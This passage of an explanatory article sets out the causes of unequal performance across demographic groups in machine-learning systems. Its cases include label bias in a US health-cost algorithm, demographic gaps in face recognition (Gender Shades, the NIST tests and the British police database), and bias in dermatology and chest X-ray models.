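Petersen and colleagues distinguish such systematic errors from random ones. If labelling mistakes within a group are purely random, a model can still learn the right rule, though it may need more data, and it will look worse than it is when tested on equally noisy labels. Systematic mistakes change the rule the model learns, and if the test labels contain the same mistakes, a corrected model can score worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that a corrected model could appear less fair when judged against biased labels.

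Labels also depend on who assigns them. For *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) asked two people from Chicago with local knowledge and two trained social work students to label 1,851 tweets with images. The students marked 2.9% and 4.8% as aggressive, while the local experts marked 13.4% and 20.3%. In about 95% of the disagreements about aggression between the two pairs, the experts had marked the tweet as aggressive and the students had not. Many of these disagreements arose from hand gestures, because the experts could tell a sign of loyalty to a gang from a sign of disrespect.

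The outsiders saw less aggression in these tweets than the experts did, although one might have expected them to see too much. Patton and colleagues suggest that the students may have been wary of reinforcing stereotypes, while for the experts a missed threat could mean the death of someone they knew. No independent record existed of what each tweet meant, so the comparison cannot show which pair was right. But a model trained on one pair's labels would learn to identify aggression differently from a model trained on the other's.

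Petersen and colleagues argue that faulty inputs, by contrast, may make the task itself harder for one group, so that some of the gap in accuracy would remain even with unlimited data and the best possible model. Breast tissue obscures part of a chest X-ray, ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be poorer, pulse oximeters can overestimate blood oxygen in people with dark skin, and credit records reveal little about people who have seldom borrowed. Larrazabal and colleagues found that for some conditions, including a collapsed lung, a model trained only on women was still less accurate for women than for men. Missing information can also make the task harder. For example, fluctuating hormone levels matter for many diagnoses in women, but a model may not have data on them.

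If developers force equal errors in this situation, they may make predictions worse for the group with the easier task without improving them for the other group, which is known as levelling down. Petersen and colleagues recommend looking for additional or better measurements instead.

Differences in noise can also make one group's data more useful to everyone. When Petersen's team trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, raising the proportion of women slightly improved accuracy for both women and men, although the total number of scans stayed the same. This may be because the same rule applies to both sexes but is easier to learn from women's scans.

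### Why inferring the group can make bad labels worse

Inferring a person's group can help a model reduce aggregation bias, but it can also increase the harm from biased labels. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of the positive cases in one group's medical images as negative. Where a classifier had trouble identifying the group (an area under the ROC curve below 0.9), the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The model applied the same rule to everyone, and the other group's correct labels largely outweighed the false ones. As the groups became easier to tell apart, the model's accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group and was mostly unaffected for the other.

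Ceccon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they relabelled every positive case in the disadvantaged group. On chest X-rays, where sex is easy to infer, the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew from 1 point to 48. In employment data, where race is hard to infer, the gap between white and non-white people grew only from 5 points to 9.

The effect of false labels also depends on the size of the group they occur in. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found in mammograms that false labels in a small, easily identified group mainly distorted the model's representation of that group, while false labels in an easily identified majority distorted its representation of every group.

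### A health programme that used cost to measure need

The best-known case of measurement bias is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They could examine its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, access that outside researchers seldom get. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

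The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments for patients with complex needs. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score for the following year, based on a year of insurance claims that included diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. The system prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

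The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how much care people receive, they also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

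The two groups' costs, however, were nearly the same at any given score. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost, and it was well calibrated for cost in both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to getting care, such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors, though they did not measure how much each contributed.

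To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. None used race as an input. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

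| Label the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. It also captured more of the illness but less of the cost.

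Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. The difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The study covered one hospital, but the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. Black patients in that dataset had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than expected from White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

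Whether the original algorithm was biased depends on what the programme was for. One of its aims was to save money, and the score predicted costs about equally well for the two groups. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes do not lower costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises, so illness is the better target. But illness is only a proxy for how much patients benefit from extra care, because those with the greatest needs may not benefit most. Health systems assume they do, but the study did not test this.

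### Why more data fixes one fault and not the other

In Suresh and Guttag's thought experiment, adding women's records improves the heart attack model, but adding women's résumés does not improve the hiring model. The medical records correctly show who had a heart attack, so each additional record gives the model better information about women, and its error falls along a learning curve.

Collecting more ratings of job applicants does not correct a bias in those ratings. Suppose that raters give women half a point less than equally suitable men, and that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. Increasing the number of women's résumés from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of their average rating from 0.2 points to 0.02, but the ratings are still half a point too low on average.

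Suresh and Guttag explain this by separating two steps in making a dataset. The first is choosing people from the population, and the second is turning their actual qualities into recorded inputs and labels. Collecting more data changes the first step, but the hiring model's fault is in the second, which every new résumé also goes through.

Badly labelled data from a group may even be worse than no data from it. Ceccon and colleagues relabelled a fifth of a disadvantaged group's positive cases. In six of eight comparisons, the gap was smaller when they left the group out of training than when they included it. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

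The heart attack model's improvement does not prove that a shortage of data on women was its only fault. Heart attacks may produce different symptoms in women and men. If the model must use one rule for both, adding women's data moves that rule towards the right one for women, just as balancing the groups in the slope example cut B's excess error from 0.81 to 0.25. The model gets better for women but worse for men, so a developer who checked only the women's results would mistake aggregation bias for a shortage of data.

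### How to tell the causes apart

Three tests can help a developer find the cause of a performance gap. The first is to check the labels, which Petersen and colleagues advise doing before trying any remedy. The other two tests are hard to interpret without reliable labels.

1. **Measure the labels again.** Take a sample from each group and obtain a more trustworthy answer for each person, such as a biopsy, a laboratory test or the judgement of people who know the community. If the original labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group, there is measurement bias. Statistical analysis of the original data cannot replace this step, because a real difference between groups and a difference in labelling can look identical.
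2. **Add similar data.** Add examples from the badly served group in stages, without removing anyone else's, and track the error for every group. If the group improves and the others do not get worse, it probably had too few examples. If the others get worse as it improves, the groups probably need different rules. When no new data is available, the developer can remove some of the existing data and see how quickly the error rises.
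3. **Fit a model to the group alone.** Compare it with the pooled model on new cases from the same group. If the group's own model is more accurate despite having less data, the pooled model has probably missed that group's rule.

| Test | Too few examples | Different rules | Biased labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the labels again | Old labels hold up | Old labels hold up | Old labels are less faithful for one group |
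| Add similar data | Group improves, others do not suffer | Group improves, others may get worse | Little or no improvement against the new labels |
| Fit a model to the group alone | Usually worse than the pooled model | Better, if the group has enough data | May be better against the old labels only |

The last test can mislead in both directions. A small group's own model may do badly because it has little data, even if the group does follow a different rule. Training a model on an equally small sample of the majority gives an idea of how much the sample size reduces accuracy. Biased labels can make a group appear to follow a different rule when it does not. If raters mark women down, a model fitted to women alone will predict women's ratings better than a pooled model does, because it has learned the raters' prejudice.

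Comparing people from different groups who have similar inputs also helps. A group may have a higher error rate only because more of its members are hard cases, such as patients with several illnesses. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that if groups differ only in their inputs, a group-blind model performs equally well on members of different groups whose inputs are the same. A gap that remains among such people needs another explanation, unless the way people entered the dataset distorted the comparison.

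A performance gap may have more than one cause. The Chicago tweets, for example, contained unusual spellings, local meanings and posts that labellers read differently. If the labels are sound and neither more data nor a separate model for the group improves performance, the available inputs may be less informative about that group, and the developer needs to measure something new.

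## Face recognition

Some of the largest measured gaps between groups come from software that analyses faces. The early evidence was about guessing a person's sex from a photograph, which is a simpler task than recognising people.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Existing benchmarks contained few dark-skinned women, so the researchers built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types, and called the first three types lighter and the last three darker. The table shows the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

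| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 73% of each product's errors. Skin type alone does not explain this, because Face++ was as accurate for darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men. The worst results showed up only in a breakdown by both skin type and sex.

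Microsoft and IBM released new versions within months, and Microsoft said it had broadened its training data. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three companies. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The contrast suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, although the three companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for.

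Amazon objected that classifying a face is a different task from recognising one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of face recognition, agreed on that point. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) note that people often cited the studies of sex classifiers as evidence against recognition algorithms that those studies had never tested. A classifier learns to choose between fixed categories, whereas a recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists, usually from people who were not in its training data.

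### 189 algorithms and 18 million photographs

Grother and colleagues measured the equivalent gaps in recognition by running 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US police mugshots, visa photographs, pictures from applications for immigration benefits, and snapshots of travellers at the border.

A face recognition system makes a false positive error when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative error when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

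With the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. With the mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false positives than men, though this difference was smaller than the one by race. Children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

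Several algorithms developed in China reversed part of the pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This is hard to explain if East Asian faces are inherently more difficult to tell apart. It fits the view that training data matters, though Grother and colleagues could not test this directly because they did not have the training data.

False negatives depended more on the photograph. In the mugshots, which police take with standardised equipment, Black and White people had the lowest rates. In the poorer border photographs, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, its page of updated results, describes two ways bad photography can produce such a gap. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera not adjusted for height will photograph very tall or short people at an angle. Better cameras and lighting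 can therefore reduce the gap in false negatives without changing the algorithm. They would have much less effect on false positives, which also occur with excellent photographs.

The harm from each type of error depends on the use. After a false negative on a phone, the owner usually has to try again, while a false positive lets a stranger unlock it. In a police search, a false positive can lead police to accuse someone with no connection to the crime.

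### One threshold for everyone

An algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Pairs showing different people should score low. If these pairs tend to score higher in one group than in another, more of them reach the threshold, and that group has more false positives.

A modest shift can have a large effect. Suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group A and on 1 in group B. Most of the scores in the two groups overlap. The threshold, however, lies far above both averages, where a bell curve falls very steeply:

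| Threshold | False matches per million pairs, group A | False matches per million pairs, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1,350 | 43 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 32 | 110 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 reduces group B's false matches by more than 1,300 per million comparisons. The difference between the two groups' false match rates shrinks but the ratio grows, so it helps to know the rates themselves. The system will also miss more true matches at the stricter threshold.

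NIST suggests that too few training examples can cause the shift. A network trained on few faces from a group has few examples from which to learn how people in that group differ, so it may give different people similar lists of numbers. This is a form of representation bias, and it can happen even when no individual face is hard to process.

A different threshold for each group could equalise false positive rates. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, explains that systems use a single threshold because they usually cannot change it according to who is in the photograph. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies instead adjust the threshold until every group has the same false positive rate and then compare false negatives. This hides the gap in false positives, which is the larger of the two and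 which people would experience when the system runs with one threshold.

### Searching a million photographs

Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, whereas a police search compares one photograph, called the probe, with the photographs of everyone in a database. Each comparison is another chance of a false match.

Let *f* be the probability of a false match in one comparison and *N* the number of photographs in the database. One comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *f*, and if the comparisons are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*. For someone who is not in the database, the chance of at least one false match is therefore

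1 − (1 − f)^N

| False match rate per comparison (f) | 1,000 photographs | 1 million photographs | 19 million photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | 85% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |

An error rate that is negligible on a phone is thus far too high for a national database, and operators of large databases need much stricter thresholds. The gap between groups also depends on the size of the database, as the table shows. If *f* is ten times as high for one group, its members are ten times as likely to be falsely matched in the small database and about six times as likely in the middle one. In the largest, nearly everyone in both groups gets a false match.

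The formula unrealistically treats every photograph in the database as equally likely to produce a false match. An algorithm seldom confuses a young man with an old woman. NIST measures *f* between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, so the number that matters most is how many people in the database resemble the person in the probe. A group over-represented in a database of arrest photographs therefore runs a higher risk of false matches, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

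Some search systems do not follow the formula. NIST cautions that it applies only when a system makes *N* separate comparisons and sorts the results, and that other designs need their own tests. An algorithm can use the rest of the database, for example, to check whether a high score stands out from the probe's other scores, which would help if a whole group's scores ran high. In the 2019 tests, some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives, even though gaps were widespread in one-to-one comparison.

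Investigators can also search without a threshold and request a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. Every search then returns 50 candidates, so the false positive rate for people outside the database is 100% in every group. This rate no longer reflects the algorithm's performance gap between groups, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews the candidates.

### The spread between algorithms

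The most accurate algorithms have not always had smaller gaps between groups, although Grother and colleagues expected them to because they make fewer errors of any kind. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), from a company that sells face comparison software, cites research on the algorithm that led NIST's ranking in March 2025. The algorithm's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

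That ratio compares the highest and lowest false match rates in NIST's table for one-to-one comparison, which divides people into 50 groups by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match. The lowest group rate can be far below that, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio very large.

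In examples from NIST's December 2025 slides on one-to-many searches, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women, and about 19 times as high for West African women, as for European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Buyers can therefore avoid much of the gap by comparing products.

These ratios partly reflect the makeup of NIST's test database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur only within a group and the simple formula applies, East Asian women had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match as Eastern European women, and West African women had about 0.4 times as many. Adjusting for this changes the ratio of 200 to about 60 and the ratio of 19 to about 50. On this rough calculation, the algorithms were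 about as poor at telling East Asian women from one another as at telling West African women from one another, despite the tenfold difference between the published figures. NIST warns that the results are useful for comparing algorithms on this database but do not apply to others.

### The British police database

British police use an algorithm with a known performance gap, and the case is well documented. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody. Officers search it with images from sources such as security cameras, phones and doorbells, a practice they call retrospective facial recognition. According to a *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, forces make around 25,000 searches a month, using an algorithm from the company Cognitec. The document summarises tests of the system that the ministry commissioned from the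 National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute.

The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2025), includes false positive rates at a lower threshold. These rates are the share of searches that return at least one candidate when the person in the probe image is not in the database.

| Person in the probe | False positive rate | Searches with a false match, per 10,000 |
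|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The rate for Black people was almost 140 times the rate for White people, and Black women accounted for most of the difference. At the setting the police used, the same algorithm found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. Someone who judged it only by that figure would not have noticed the gap.

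Police chiefs knew of the problem more than a year before the public did. Documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

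According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces saw this as the loss of a useful tactic. A higher threshold removes false matches as well as true ones, so to judge the trade-off, the police would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct. The documents as reported do not give that figure. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

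The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October for publication, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Home Office published the report in December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

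The Home Office wrote in its summary that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. Later figures suggest it was not the strict one. Citing the police inspectorate's findings, CaraComp reports that forces made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match.

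The government has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. A spokesperson said it had no statistically significant bias, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests states only that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups. It adds that the police may consider changing the national settings as a matter of operational policy. An algorithm that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another, and the police have already lowered one to get more leads.

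### Trained people check every match

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm makes no decisions and that later checks protect the public from its bias. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and the police must find other evidence before they act.

Human checks reduce the number of people harmed by false matches, but they do not necessarily make the risk more equal. Suppose reviewers reject 95% of false matches, whoever is in the photograph. At the laboratory's lower setting, false matches that survive review would fall from 4 to 0.2 per 10,000 searches for White people and from 990 to about 50 for Black women, leaving the ratio between the groups unchanged. To make the risk equal, reviewers would have to be better at spotting errors in the groups for which the algorithm makes the most.

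There is little reason to expect human reviewers to catch false matches reliably. A false match from a database of 19 million is one of the faces the algorithm rated most similar to the person searched for, so reviewers get unusually difficult pairs. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces, that their ability varies widely, and that their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex together with those of the person in the photograph.

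In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on how the checks worked in practice. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, reports that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they acted inappropriately. Inspectors also found users searching with images that were blurred or showed several faces. They concluded that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

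These findings undermine a defence that depends on officers always carrying out the checks, though they do not show that the checks usually fail. The risk falls mainly on the groups with the most false matches.

As of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrest resulting from a search of the database. DIGIT reported that police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, attributed the absence of known harm to individuals more to luck than to design. This absence is also weak evidence of safety. According to CaraComp's account of the inspection, police did not always record their use of the technology, so a person who became a suspect through a false match might never find out. A count of arrests also excludes people whom the police questioned and let go.

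The inspectors found that no comprehensive law governs the technology. A week before they published their report, the government promised new laws. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announces new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026. Most of the people arrested were not White.

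Scientific American's *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart* describes one early case, the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from suburban Detroit. Police handcuffed him in front of his family and neighbours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and he spent hours in a cell. State police had run footage from the shop through face recognition software, which wrongly identified him. The article also describes the later arrest of a Black man from Georgia after another false match.

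The longest detention the Federation describes, however, was of a White grandmother from Tennessee, who spent nearly six months in jail. People in groups with lower false positive rates can still be jailed for months once the police accept a false match.

Nine cases are too few to estimate how the risk differs by race, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Even a complete list would not isolate the algorithm's contribution, because the number of false matches in a group also depends on how often the police search for its members and how many of them are in the database. A higher error rate for one group can do more harm if the police also use face recognition on that group more often. Bot Mutiny reports that in South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those whom officers chose to check by face recognition in 2025, but about 7% of the population.

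Shops have also acted on false matches. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used a system that produced thousands of them, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Staff confronted customers, banned some from stores and searched an 11-year-old girl. The commission reports that false positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities. In 2023 it barred the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years.

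### Training on balanced sets of faces

If a shortage of training faces causes the shift in similarity scores, a balanced training set should remove the shift. The low false positive rates of some Chinese algorithms on East Asian faces give this idea some support, but experiments that vary the training data directly have given it less.

*How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), by Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, tested whether balancing the training data between men and women makes face recognition equally accurate for both. The researchers trained 42 networks on sets with different proportions of men and women. Training on equal numbers did not close the accuracy gap, which was smallest with an unbalanced set. The mixture that minimised the gap did not give the best accuracy for women, for men or on average.

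Gwilliam and colleagues found a similar result for race in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021). Networks trained only on African faces were less biased than networks trained on equal numbers of faces from each racial group. Training sets weighted toward African faces also gave more equal results. This is consistent with the learning curves described earlier. If one group's error falls more slowly as its data grows, that group can still have a higher error when every group has the same amount of data.

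Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a balanced dataset. Datasets usually give each person a single ethnic label, as if everyone with that label were equally typical of the group. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), Neto and colleagues replaced this label with a continuous one that records how strongly a face is associated with each ethnicity. For example, two datasets could each contain 1,000 people labelled as African. If the average strength of association with African ethnicity is 0.9 in one and 0.6 in the other, the first contains the equivalent of 900 fully typical faces and the second 600.

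Neto and colleagues created more than 20 training sets and trained more than 65 models. Models trained on data balanced by the continuous labels consistently outperformed those trained on data balanced by the usual categories. Balanced data may therefore have had disappointing results partly because the balancing was crude. But the continuous labels must come from a judgement about what a typical member of a group looks like, and an error in that judgement would skew the balance of the data.

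Balancing the training set also leaves other causes of unequal performance in place, such as bad lighting at a border post, the makeup of a police database or a threshold that the police have lowered. A developer who has balanced the data still has to measure false positives for each group with the threshold and the kind of database that the system will use.

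## Medical models

In medicine, a biopsy or blood test can often show whether a model was right, so researchers have a better chance of finding out why the model performs worse for one group. The causes they have found differ by type of model.

### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

Many dermatology models were trained on two public archives, HAM10000 and ISIC. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions* reports that dark skin is significantly under-represented in both. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes the same gap in validation data, where under 3% of cases had Fitzpatrick type V skin and only one had type VI, the darkest.

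Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built a better test from Stanford clinic records. Their Diverse Dermatology Images collection has 656 photographs of biopsied lesions, with 208 on light skin (types I and II), 241 on intermediate skin and 207 on dark skin (types V and VI). The researchers matched the light and dark groups by diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph, so differences in these factors could not easily explain a gap in performance. They then tested how well three existing models distinguished malignant lesions from benign ones. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

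| Model | Original test data | Light skin | Dark skin | Light skin, after fine-tuning | Dark skin, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | not possible | not possible |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. It detected 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin, while ModelDerm detected 41% on light skin and 12% on dark skin. The third model, trained on the HAM10000 archive, classified most lesions as benign regardless of skin tone, because its threshold suited its original test data but not these photographs.

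Fine-tuning on the new photographs closed the gap for both models whose parameters the researchers could change, and both models also improved on light skin. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on too few examples of dark skin. However, the fine-tuning and test photographs came from the same clinics, so some of the improvement may be specific to those clinics' cameras and patients.

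An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021), tried to close the gap without new data by retraining DeepDerm with three methods meant to make a model reliable across groups. The best method scored 0.62 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, almost the same as the original DeepDerm. This was a hard test for the methods because the training data didn't include patients' skin tones, so the researchers had to define the groups by the source of the photograph.

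The labels are a second problem, because developers often have dermatologists label training photographs by eye. When three dermatologists judged the Stanford photographs, their majority vote caught 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Among common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. A developer who collected many more photographs of dark skin and labelled them this way would therefore reduce representation bias but add measurement bias.

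### Skin tone or unfamiliar diseases?

Even on light skin, all three models did far worse than on their original test data, so skin tone cannot fully explain the drop. The Stanford collection includes rare diseases that were scarce or absent in the models' training data. When Daneshjou and colleagues excluded these diseases, ModelDerm's overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.74 and its gap between light and dark skin disappeared. The other two models still had a gap. ModelDerm was trained on images of White and Asian patients, while the others were trained mostly on images of White patients.

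Two later studies suggest that disease matters more than skin tone. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) tested a Google model, trained on 41,290 cases, on patients from 22 Californian clinics that had supplied none of its data. The right diagnosis was among the model's first three suggestions in 74% of cases photographed by clinicians and 71% of those photographed by patients. Its errors were significantly associated with the kind of condition, but not with age, sex or skin type. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of conditions in the model's development data, accuracy rose to 84% and 79%. Retraining with extra examples of the less familiar conditions had a similar effect.

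This is one of the few tests in a new setting that found no demographic gap, but it could easily have missed one for dark skin. Only 63 of the patients had recorded skin of type V or VI, so the margin of error on the model's accuracy for them is about 11 percentage points in either direction.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the effects of unfamiliar diseases and skin tone. A model trained on skin cancer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies for each category) of 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on a collection of mostly rashes, infections and other conditions it had not learned. On the Stanford photographs, the gap between the best- and worst-served skin tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across the four models tested, and the worst-served group was not always the darkest. With only 55 to 77 test photographs per group,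 noise would produce some gap between the three groups even if their true scores were equal.

The comparison is also lopsided, because one side changes all the diseases while the other changes skin tone and keeps the diseases the same. Changing all the diseases would be expected to reduce performance more. But the comparison shows that training a model on photographs of cancers on dark skin would not prepare it for a clinic where most patients have eczema or scabies. Kunwor and colleagues found that a model already trained on a wide range of skin diseases could adapt to the new categories with about ten labelled examples of each.

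Measuring skin tone adds uncertainty. The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and critics say that it divides light skin more finely than dark. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) trained models on finer and coarser skin tone groupings, found that the choice mattered, and recommended a different scale. Still, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin.

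### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined which patients a model wrongly declares healthy. They used 707,626 images from three public collections from US hospitals and trained networks to predict the label "no finding", which means that none of the listed diseases is present. A false positive for this label is an ill patient whom the model declares healthy. If a hospital used such a model to decide whom doctors see first, that patient would wait longer.

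In the collection from a Boston hospital, the networks missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate of missed disease was often even higher in patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The networks received only the images, without the patients' demographic or insurance information.

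A collection from Stanford also showed higher rates for women and younger patients. In the third collection, from the National Institutes of Health, rates were highest among men and people over 80. The NIH hospital admits only patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and the test data included very few people over 80.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. The networks were therefore more likely to label these patients healthy, rather than just less accurate for them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned, and perhaps amplified, doctors' tendency to underdiagnose the same groups.

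### Biased labels or different patients?

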